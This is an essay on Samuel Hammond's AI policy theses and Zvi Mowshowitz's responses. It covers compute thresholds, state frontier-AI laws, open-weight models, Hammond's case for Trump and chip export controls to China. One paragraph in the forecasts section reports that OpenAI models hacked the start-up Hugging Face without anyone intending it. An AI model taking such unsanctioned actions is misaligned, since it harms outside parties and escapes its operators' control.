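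The last two groups are more speculative. Hammond thinks genetic engineering might produce people with IQs around 1,000, and he leaves open whether AI will be as important as the printing press or as photosynthesis. In *Sam Hammond*, a podcast episode about the theses, Khan puts photosynthesis at the outer edge of the range. For the next generation, Hammond expected something more like the arrival of cars, electricity and aircraft.

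### The argument for a compute threshold

Group I begins with the claim that the United States has a national interest in knowing what frontier models can do. Hammond would use training compute to decide which companies must report. A rule with a very high compute threshold covers only a handful of developers.

Many people in the technology industry wanted governments to regulate AI by its "use" or its "risk" instead, which sounds friendlier to markets. Hammond replies that this often produces much broader rules, and he cites the European Union's AI Act. If a government declares AI in hiring to be high-risk, every employer that screens applications with software has legal duties, even if the software is crude, and officials must do the same for lending, schools and hospitals. Mowshowitz strongly agreed. He wrote that a government regulating uses has to check on everyone's use of everything,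 whereas a lab can deal with a rule about the technology itself and leave its customers free.

The legal basis for the threshold was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. President Biden used it in his executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. Hammond thought the Act appropriate because sufficiently advanced AI raises real national security risks. He added that a person could doubt AGI was near and still want the disclosures. The government would get a warning if that person turned out to be wrong, and otherwise would only have read some unnecessary reports. Mowshowitz's blunter reason for using the Act was that Congress could not pass anything and the president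 had no other tool.

Opponents suspected regulatory capture, in which large companies welcome a rule because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Hammond answered that the tests would apply only to training runs costing more than $100 million. If testing and paperwork cost $1 million, a start-up raising $100 million would need to raise $101 million instead. Mowshowitz accepted this, though he noted that officials could in theory add requirements until compliance cost tens of millions. He thought a lab had more to fear from failing the test than from paying for it.

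Mowshowitz expected the threshold's errors to be harmless cases where a company uses a lot of compute badly and has to report a mediocre model. The harder problem, and the one that has since caused concern, is the models a threshold misses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶, although federal testers judged them far easier to hijack than similar American models. Hammond himself suggests in group III that self-improving AI could become dangerous on existing hardware, which is a reason to distrust any fixed threshold. But he called the threshold a temporary measure, and that qualification has held up well. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, still considers compute a workable proxy but wants definitions that keep up with what models can do.

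### What became of the policy

Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In group II, Hammond had argued for giving officials discretion rather than passing detailed statutes, because events were moving fast and a law written at a turning point may define its subject wrongly. The repeal shows a drawback of that approach, since the discretion that made the policy easy to adjust also let the next president abolish it with a signature.

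The states then took over, which Hammond had not wanted. One of his theses advises them to modernise their own agencies and avoid "an incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations." California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have made developers test their largest models and exposed them to liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he argued that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", the Kiowa County Press reported. According to an earlier Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), critics also complained that the bill's threshold would go out of date, and later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability.

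Newsom signed one of these, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026) lists its main requirements as published risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. From 2027 a state department must also report every year on whether the threshold still makes sense. New York passed a similar law in late 2025 and Illinois in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) suggested that the state laws were converging on a de facto national standard, so they have turned out to conflict less than Hammond feared. They also have support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

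The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules displace conflicting state ones. None of these is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, maintains that the administration has no power to pre-empt state law without one. Colorado weakened its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. That Act regulated high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, which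 is the kind of AI law Hammond liked least.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with support from both parties, is the closest thing in Congress to group I. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The hard part is deciding what states may still regulate. A House draft in June would have stopped them from regulating model development for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. The July bill would bar new state duties on developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its Democratic sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting any stricter state law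 stand.

Hammond wrote that Congress would need to be more productive than at any time since Franklin Roosevelt. Mowshowitz replied that no such Congress exists, and that the actual Congress would have to get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react. So far it has not done so. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, and Democrats take over the House in January. For now, there are three state laws on frontier models and no federal one.

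### When enforcement becomes cheap

The best idea in group II applies even to laws that have nothing to do with AI. Legislators set penalties on the assumption that officials will catch only some offenders, so cheap monitoring makes those penalties harsher. The Tesla recall over rolling stops is one example.

Suppose the fine for rolling through a stop sign is $200 and the police catch one offence in a hundred. Each offence then costs the driver $2 on average, so someone who does it 250 times a year pays about $500. If AI cameras catch every offence, the same driver pays $50,000 a year. The legislature would have to cut the fine to $2 to keep the average penalty the same.

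In reality the driver would learn to stop, and some people would call that a success. This is a good reply for laws that the public wants everyone to obey, such as those against tax fraud, but a poor one for sweeping rules that legislators wrote because they trusted the police to use judgement. Hammond concludes that all laws will in effect become stricter unless the country liberalises broadly. The example supports the narrower conclusion that legislatures should lower penalties as detection improves and repeal rules that nobody would want enforced every time. Even that would mean reviewing thousands of laws. Mowshowitz thought Hammond's point important and underrated, and extended it beyond the law to all the small frictions that keep other systems working.

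### Where Mowshowitz disagreed

Mowshowitz agreed with 71 of the theses and disagreed with 23. He was undecided on one, that consciousness will be an inevitable feature of certain AI systems, because he was unsure what "consciousness" meant. He acknowledged that the total is generous to Hammond, since some theses are plain facts and others are only about what "may" happen. He estimated that he agreed with about 60 percent of the substantive claims.

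Several of the disagreements are about open source, which in AI usually means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Hammond saw large benefits in releasing models like Meta's Llama 3 and thought no major open model had yet been dangerous. He saw no point in restricting abilities that were already cheap and widespread, and warned that restrictions could keep defensive tools from spreading. He expected the most dangerous models to be expensive, at least at first, so he wanted the government to monitor the most advanced models instead. He also thought the debate was mainly about Meta, and that its shareholders had no interest in releasing an unfriendly AI.

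Mowshowitz answered that advocates of open source held sincere philosophical views and weren't doing Meta's bidding. He thought openness helped attackers much more than defenders. He also rejected Hammond's suggestion that an ordinary public company has stronger incentives to avoid catastrophe than a lab with a nonprofit board and an unpaid chief executive. He saw no obvious reason why owning shares in Meta would make Mark Zuckerberg worry more about extinction. Mowshowitz has the better case, at least on the advocates' motives, since the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese labs and the argument has continued without Meta at the centre of it.

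The two men were closer on state laws. Mowshowitz agreed that states should mostly stay out of AI regulation, but he made an exception for SB 1047 because he thought somebody had to act and Congress would not. He hoped the bill would be a template for a federal law, and he worried that California might refuse to step aside when one came. SB 1047 died, but its successor became a template, first for Illinois and arguably for the FRONTIER Act. The fight he worried about, over stricter state laws, is now under way.

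In Group V, Hammond called e/acc and effective altruism, which tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, two sides of the same rationalist coin. He said e/acc was rooted in Nietzschean atheism and effective altruism in Christian humanism. Mowshowitz strongly rejected the comparison, replying that effective altruists call themselves utilitarians and people should believe them, while e/acc was mostly playing with memes.

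Hammond also wrote that it "genuinely isn't obvious" whether Trump or Biden would be better for existential risk from AI. Mowshowitz preferred Biden because Biden had issued the executive order and Trump had promised to repeal it, which he later did. Mowshowitz conceded that someone who expects disaster by default could prefer the less predictable candidate, an argument Hammond went on to develop.

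The sharpest economic disagreement was over jobs. Hammond claimed that technological unemployment is possible only if market capitalism collapses. He expected rising productivity to push up wages everywhere, including in jobs like nursing and teaching where output per worker hardly grows, until employers turned to AI for those too. Mowshowitz called this very optimistic because it assumes that AI mostly makes workers more valuable. He thought permanent unemployment arrives when AI takes both a person's job and the job they would have moved to, and that capitalism could survive this.

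Economists in this dispute often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that people will still be relatively better at something even if machines are better at everything. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, reports that Mowshowitz accepted that AGI would not make human labour worthless, but thought wages might fall below what people need to live on. The usual precedent is horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the American horse population was 70 percent below its peak by 1950 and 85 percent below by 1960. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but their work no longer paid for their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote, so they might live well without wages, but they would still be unemployed, which makes Hammond's claim too strong.

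Hammond updated his post to say that he had added clarifications in Mowshowitz's comment section. Tyler Cowen responded much more briefly. By Mowshowitz's account, he found the list interesting but did not share its view. Cowen said at the time that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #65* that the timing of that claim could hardly have been worse. The claim was premature, as three states have since passed laws that the movement wanted.

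### How the forecasts have done

Most of the theses are too vague to score. Four of them are specific enough to check, and Mowshowitz gave each a probability.

| Hammond's forecast | Mowshowitz's probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The previous 12 months of AI progress were the slowest for the foreseeable future | 85% (for the next five years) | Right so far |
| Going beyond human reasoning will need methods such as reinforcement learning | 75% | Largely right |
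| The gap between closed and open models will grow | 75% | No clear growth in months, though probably some in ability |
| Within two years, many open-source advocates will agree that some frontier models are too dangerous to release | About 25% | Not shown |

The first forecast was easy to meet, because the year before the theses began with GPT-4 and ended with models that Mowshowitz considered only a little better. Progress has been much faster since then, although his five-year window runs until 2029.

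Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, rather than by having it predict the next word of human text. Mowshowitz was not sure it was necessary, because he thought a model that could predict everything people write would have to be at least as smart as the smartest of them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and the other leading labs soon did the same. Models trained this way now solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. Nobody has proved that prediction alone would have failed, but the labs have invested heavily on the assumption that it would. Hammond also wrote that people had been too quick to dismiss the dangers of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz put the probability that this was true at only 40 percent, which looks low now that every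 frontier lab depends on the method.

The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on whether it is measured in time or ability. Dborin's *Prediction* measures it as the time since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on the same index. According to a comment on Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, matched a version of GPT-4 from about eight months earlier, which gives a rough baseline. Dborin predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but that date has passed and the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Measured in time, the gap has neither closed nor clearly grown. But if the lag stays at eight months while the frontier moves twice as fast, the difference in ability doubles, and by that measure Hammond was probably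 right.

The first part of his forecast about open-source advocates came true, as frontier models became dangerous enough to alarm legislators. In July 2026 members of both parties proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited an incident in which OpenAI models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. There is much less sign that many open-source advocates have changed their minds, and Mowshowitz had expected them to hold out until an actual catastrophe. Hammond had ended his group of theses on open source with the remark that "releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony." In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz points out a gap in a proposed shutdown rule, which exempts open-weight models because they cannot have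 a kill switch.

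## The case for Trump, and the dispute over AI chips for China

Hammond expanded his remark that Trump might be no worse than Biden for AI risk into an essay, "The EA Case for Trump 2024". He published it on *Second Best* in the summer of 2024, after Kamala Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, and cross-posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He called the title "somewhat tongue-in-cheek" because he is not quite an effective altruist, but he meant the argument seriously.

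### Judging a president by results

Hammond asks readers to imagine that they are casting the deciding vote, and to compare only what would happen under each candidate. He counts personal character and good intentions only so far as they change the outcome, and leaves out issues that neither candidate can affect. He thinks abortion is largely one of these, because the Supreme Court has already overturned Roe v. Wade.

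Much of the essay is an ordinary case for a Republican. Hammond expected Trump to undo the price controls on medicines that, by one estimate, would keep 135 new drugs off the market by 2039. He disliked Harris's plan to cap rent increases by large landlords. He also hoped Trump would admit more skilled immigrants, reasoning that voters would accept this more readily from a president who had been harsh about the border.

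Hammond's argument about AI starts from the possibility that AGI would arrive during the next presidency and matter more than everything else on the ballot. He borrows a distinction from the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democrats as a coalition of social groups and the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement. Interest groups press for things that affect their members now. The dangers of AGI were still mostly theoretical, so Hammond thought a party that acts on ideas would anticipate them more easily. He expected Democratic groups to turn AI policy towards bias and discrimination, and to resist the reforms AI would require. "Would you entrust the future of humanity to Randi Weingarten?" he asked, referring to the head of a large teachers' union.

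His precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production and, by an estimate he cites, saved 140,000 American lives. No lobby had asked for the programme, which drew on a 2019 report in which White House economists argued that making a vaccine quickly does more to prevent infections in a pandemic than making it more effective.

The 2019 report is better evidence for Hammond than Operation Warp Speed itself, because the economists wrote it before the pandemic. Trump launched Warp Speed in May 2020, when the danger was already real. A party that acts on ideas can also drop a good one just as easily. In August 2025 Trump's health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

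Hammond also had inside information from sitting on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a plan that conservative groups had drawn up for the next Republican administration. He reported that Trump's "supposed shadow transition takes AGI and its associated risks seriously." His report is some evidence, but readers could not check it, and Trump was publicly disowning Project 2025 at the time.

The essay ends by arguing that if the first country to reach AGI has even a modest chance of gaining a decisive economic and military advantage, that country must be the United States. This argument favours Trump only if he would manage the race with China better than Harris. The Biden administration had introduced the controls on chip sales to China, which Hammond regards as America's most important advantage.

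### The higher-variance president

The ninety-five theses contain a related argument that people who expect AI to go badly by default should want a higher-variance president, one whose results could be much better or much worse than normal. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of going well under a conventional president. An erratic president either makes a bold move that raises the chance to 30 percent or a blunder that lowers it to zero. If both are equally likely, the average chance is 15 percent, so a pessimist should take the gamble. An optimist who starts at 90 percent should refuse it, because the bold move can add at most 10 points and a blunder might take away 30, for an average of 80 percent.

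The pessimist has little to lose, so the gamble can make sense, but only if the bold move happens more than one time in three. If it happens one time in four, the pessimist's chance falls to 7.5 percent, and the conventional president is the better choice. So unpredictability alone is not a good reason to choose Trump, even for someone who thinks disaster is likely. Hammond needed a reason to expect that enough of Trump's surprises on AI would be good, and he came closest to giving one in his claims about ideology and Project 2025.

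### What the critics said

Forum readers voted the post down, and several complained that it left out farm animals, a major concern of effective altruists, and PEPFAR, the HIV programme that George W. Bush started. One commenter pointed out that Trump had already reduced PEPFAR's funding. Another thought Hammond had written a case for Mitt Romney, because the real Trump was hostile to trade and had tried to overturn an election.

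One objection holds even under Hammond's own rule for judging candidates. The arrival of AGI would probably bring crises, and nobody can predict a president's decisions in a crisis from a party platform. Judgement and honesty matter most then, so Hammond would have to count character because it directly affects outcomes.

The same commenter attacked the argument about China, saying that the belief that good people must build a dangerous machine before bad people do has a poor record. The commenter suspected that spreading this belief among the founders of AI labs was the most harmful thing effective altruism had done. In his essay, Hammond relies on how much the winner would gain and doesn't consider whether a race would make both sides less careful.

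Foreign aid turned out to be the most serious omission. *The comprehensive case against Trump*, a later Forum post, describes how Trump shut off nearly all of it by executive order, and Elon Musk's DOGE then dismantled most of the American aid agency. The programmes they cut included PEPFAR, which had cost about $14 per American a year and saved around 19 million lives. The post predicts that the cuts will kill millions of people. Hammond had asked readers to count lives, and even a tenth of that toll would exceed the number of American lives he credited Warp Speed with saving.

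Nathan Labenz interviewed Hammond at length on his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, days before the election. In the episode, *The Case for Trump and the Future of AI* (2024), Labenz first explained why he would vote for Harris. He was worried about Trump's style of leadership and about relations with China, and he wanted a president who looked for gains that both countries could share. They then discussed racing China and the chip ban, where their positions are hardest to reconcile because cooperation on AI requires some trust, and refusing to sell China AI chips does not build it.

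### "Too soon to tell"

In the spring of 2025, *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* compared Hammond's essay with the cases for Trump made by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and the political writer Richard Hanania. Ngo had hoped that Silicon Valley would reinvigorate the government. That already looked like wishful thinking, but the review found him basically right that Trump would threaten the left's hold on institutions. Hanania had expected tariffs to stay modest. On election day, traders in a prediction market he had set up saw only a 35 percent chance that the average tariff would reach 6 percent in 2025. By April, Hanania was calling his vote a mistake.

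Hammond's essay was harder to grade because few of its claims were specific. The review said he got the focus on China he wanted. But to argue that AI safety was not a partisan issue, he had cited a poll in which 64 percent of Republicans backed Biden's AI order, which Trump repealed on taking office. The review also said that all three cases put too much weight on the party's history and too little on Trump himself. In Trump's first term, an adviser reportedly took trade documents off his desk to stop him from signing them, but nobody seemed to be doing that now.

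Hammond judged that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", the bad end of the range of possible results, but his official position was still "too soon to tell." That answer was reasonable for AGI, which had not arrived, but less so for tariffs and foreign aid, where the results were coming in. Wright (2025), in *Untangling Trump's Tariff Logic*, titled part of a conversation with him that April "Sam reconsiders his support for Trump, sort of". Hammond does not seem to have published a fuller reassessment since.

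On tariffs, he accepted the diagnosis and disliked the treatment. According to the summary of an April interview in TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), he agreed that the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency had hollowed out American manufacturing. He thought China's underlying problem was that its households consume too little, so its factories dump the surplus abroad. But he feared that rebalancing trade all at once could bring down share and property prices. He would have put $600 billion of tariff revenue into 200 small nuclear reactors, because China had added 446 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year while America, he said, had added nothing. (The American figure is wrong. Developers added nearly 50 gigawatts in 2024, most of it solar power and batteries.)

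The record on AI risk looked better for Hammond a year later. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported in May that the team was close to adopting many of Biden's policies. Republicans could take the danger seriously. But by then Anthropic's Mythos model had made the danger concrete by showing that AI could be very good at hacking, and Hammond had expected ideology to make Republicans act before such a demonstration.

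### Why chips are the lever

Hammond complained mainly that the tariffs distracted the Commerce Department from chips. A trained model is a file, so anyone who downloads or steals it can copy it, and training methods spread almost as easily. Advanced chips are much harder to copy. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a country that cannot buy them needs years to develop a substitute. Export controls, which limit the sale of specified goods abroad, therefore give Washington some influence over how much AI China can build.

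In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a surprisingly low training cost, and some commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Hammond's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, disagreed in an unsigned post, *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). The foundation argued that the controls had taken full effect only in October 2023, and that DeepSeek had used chips that were legal to import before then. Because new chips take two or three years to reach users, the effect would grow as Chinese companies' stockpiles aged. The controls were also meant to limit China's total computing power, and one good model did not show that they had failed to do so. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the chip bans were a problem for the company and that money never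 was.

The post compares DeepSeek's efficiency to a trick that lets a car go ten times as far on the same petrol, which would make oil reserves more valuable. This is true only if people then want to drive much more. Demand for AI has grown in this way so far, and the largest American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres.

Controls also depend on state capacity, because somebody has to enforce them. In his written testimony, *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security*, Hammond asked Congress to give the bureau, which enforces the controls, the full $223.4 million it had requested for 2025, an increase of about $43 million. According to the Foundation for American Innovation post, the agency works from "a giant spreadsheet" and Chinese companies can rent forbidden chips through foreign cloud services. The post recommends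 that Congress close the cloud gap and that the Commerce Department stop sales of the H20 chip.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with Biden's controls. American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* puts its computing power at 15 percent of the H100's, the chip behind many leading American models. The H20 is therefore poorly suited to training large models, though it is much better at running them.

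A model generates text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. Suppose these take up 50 gigabytes. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 80 pieces a second for a single user. The H100 can read about 3,350, so its limit is 67. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because calculation then limits the speed. But reasoning models like R1 generate thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so a chip that generates text quickly is valuable even if it calculates slowly.

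In the April 2025 interview, Hammond said that $16 billion of H20 orders were waiting to ship and that America could not allow the chips into China. He feared that the Commerce Department was too busy with tariffs to act, but it acted within days. Kahn (2025) reported in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough to contain* that Nvidia told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge for the lost sales. That is about 25 times the annual budget Hammond had requested for the agency that enforces the controls.

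The ban lasted three months. In July NVIDIA announced that the government had assured it of licences, and the following month the company agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Hammond joined Carson, Cass and colleagues, among them former national security officials and prominent conservatives, in signing *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*, an open letter of protest to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They wrote that the April ban had been right, and that the sales were a question of national security rather than trade.

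Trump went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200, which the Hoover Institution (2025) described as about six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so Trump had agreed to sell China roughly what the 2023 controls denied it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

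The argument then moved to Congress. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a range of export control bills in April, while the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips stay where they are supposed to be, was making its way through Congress. Hammond, who had made the case for Trump two years earlier, signed another letter that year, this time with only Griswold and Chartan, asking Congress to be stricter with China than Trump had been. The letter, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, asked legislators to use the annual defence bill to tighten controls on chips and on the machines that make them.

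### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Lutnick defended the H20 decision by arguing that America should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). Programmers who learn Nvidia's software find it hard to switch, and those who never learn it will write for Huawei's chips instead. Sales also pay for Nvidia's research. Castro (2025), in *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*, called the decision a "welcome course correction". He argued that Nvidia had built the chip to comply with the rules, and that blocking it anyway sent the wrong signal to American companies and foreign markets.

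China's dependence on American chips is useful to the United States only if China cannot escape it, and China's government has been trying to do so for years. Soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing began discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips. The sales could also help China through the period when it is weakest, by letting it run its best models on imported chips while it develops its own.

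Evidence from 2026 shows a very large gap between American and Chinese hardware. In June, David Feith, a former National Security Council official who had also signed the July letter, gave Congress estimates of the year's output, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. The estimates were about 6.89 million for American-designed chips and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei's. Even the higher Huawei figure is about a fortieth of the American one. Feith wants stricter controls, but he also cites public statements by leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek that limited access to advanced chips is the major constraint on their ambitions. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expected China to take until late 2027 to make a chip as good as the H100, which would put it five years behind.

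Chinese chips are nevertheless coming into use. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that strong open-weight models in China had begun to run on chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon, and that developers had started to train some models on domestic chips. It also linked the controls to faster Chinese chip production. That is a drawback of the policy, though China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and the output figures suggest that Huawei is limited by manufacturing capacity rather than demand. On balance, the evidence favours Hammond over Lutnick for the next few years, because selling H200s would relieve a shortage that China cannot yet relieve itself.

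The shortage's effect on China's best models is less clear. The Foundation for American Innovation post predicted that America's hardware lead would become "clear and compounding", and it has, but the best Chinese models are still only some months behind. Copying may be part of the explanation. In *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode from July 2026, host Sebastian Mallaby mentions that the Trump administration had denounced China for reverse engineering American models. Chip controls do little to prevent that. They do more to limit how many copies of a model China can run, which is increasingly important as companies put large teams of AI agents to work. In *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (American Affairs, 2026), Hammond and Farrell Gregory also emphasize scale, arguing that only America and China can assemble the talent,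 data, energy and computing power that frontier AI now requires.

Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* identifies four beliefs behind the chip policy: that competition with China is everything, that AGI is near, that whoever gets there first will probably win, and that control of chips is America's big advantage. Hammond holds some version of each. The third has the least evidence, since American labs have led throughout without yet giving the country a decisive advantage over China.

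A large lead in computing also weakens the usual argument against safety rules, that they would let China catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety legislation would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. American companies could then train models about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times. If that estimate is right, the oversight of frontier labs that Hammond had asked for in his theses would reduce the American lead only slightly, and large sales of H200s would probably reduce it much more.
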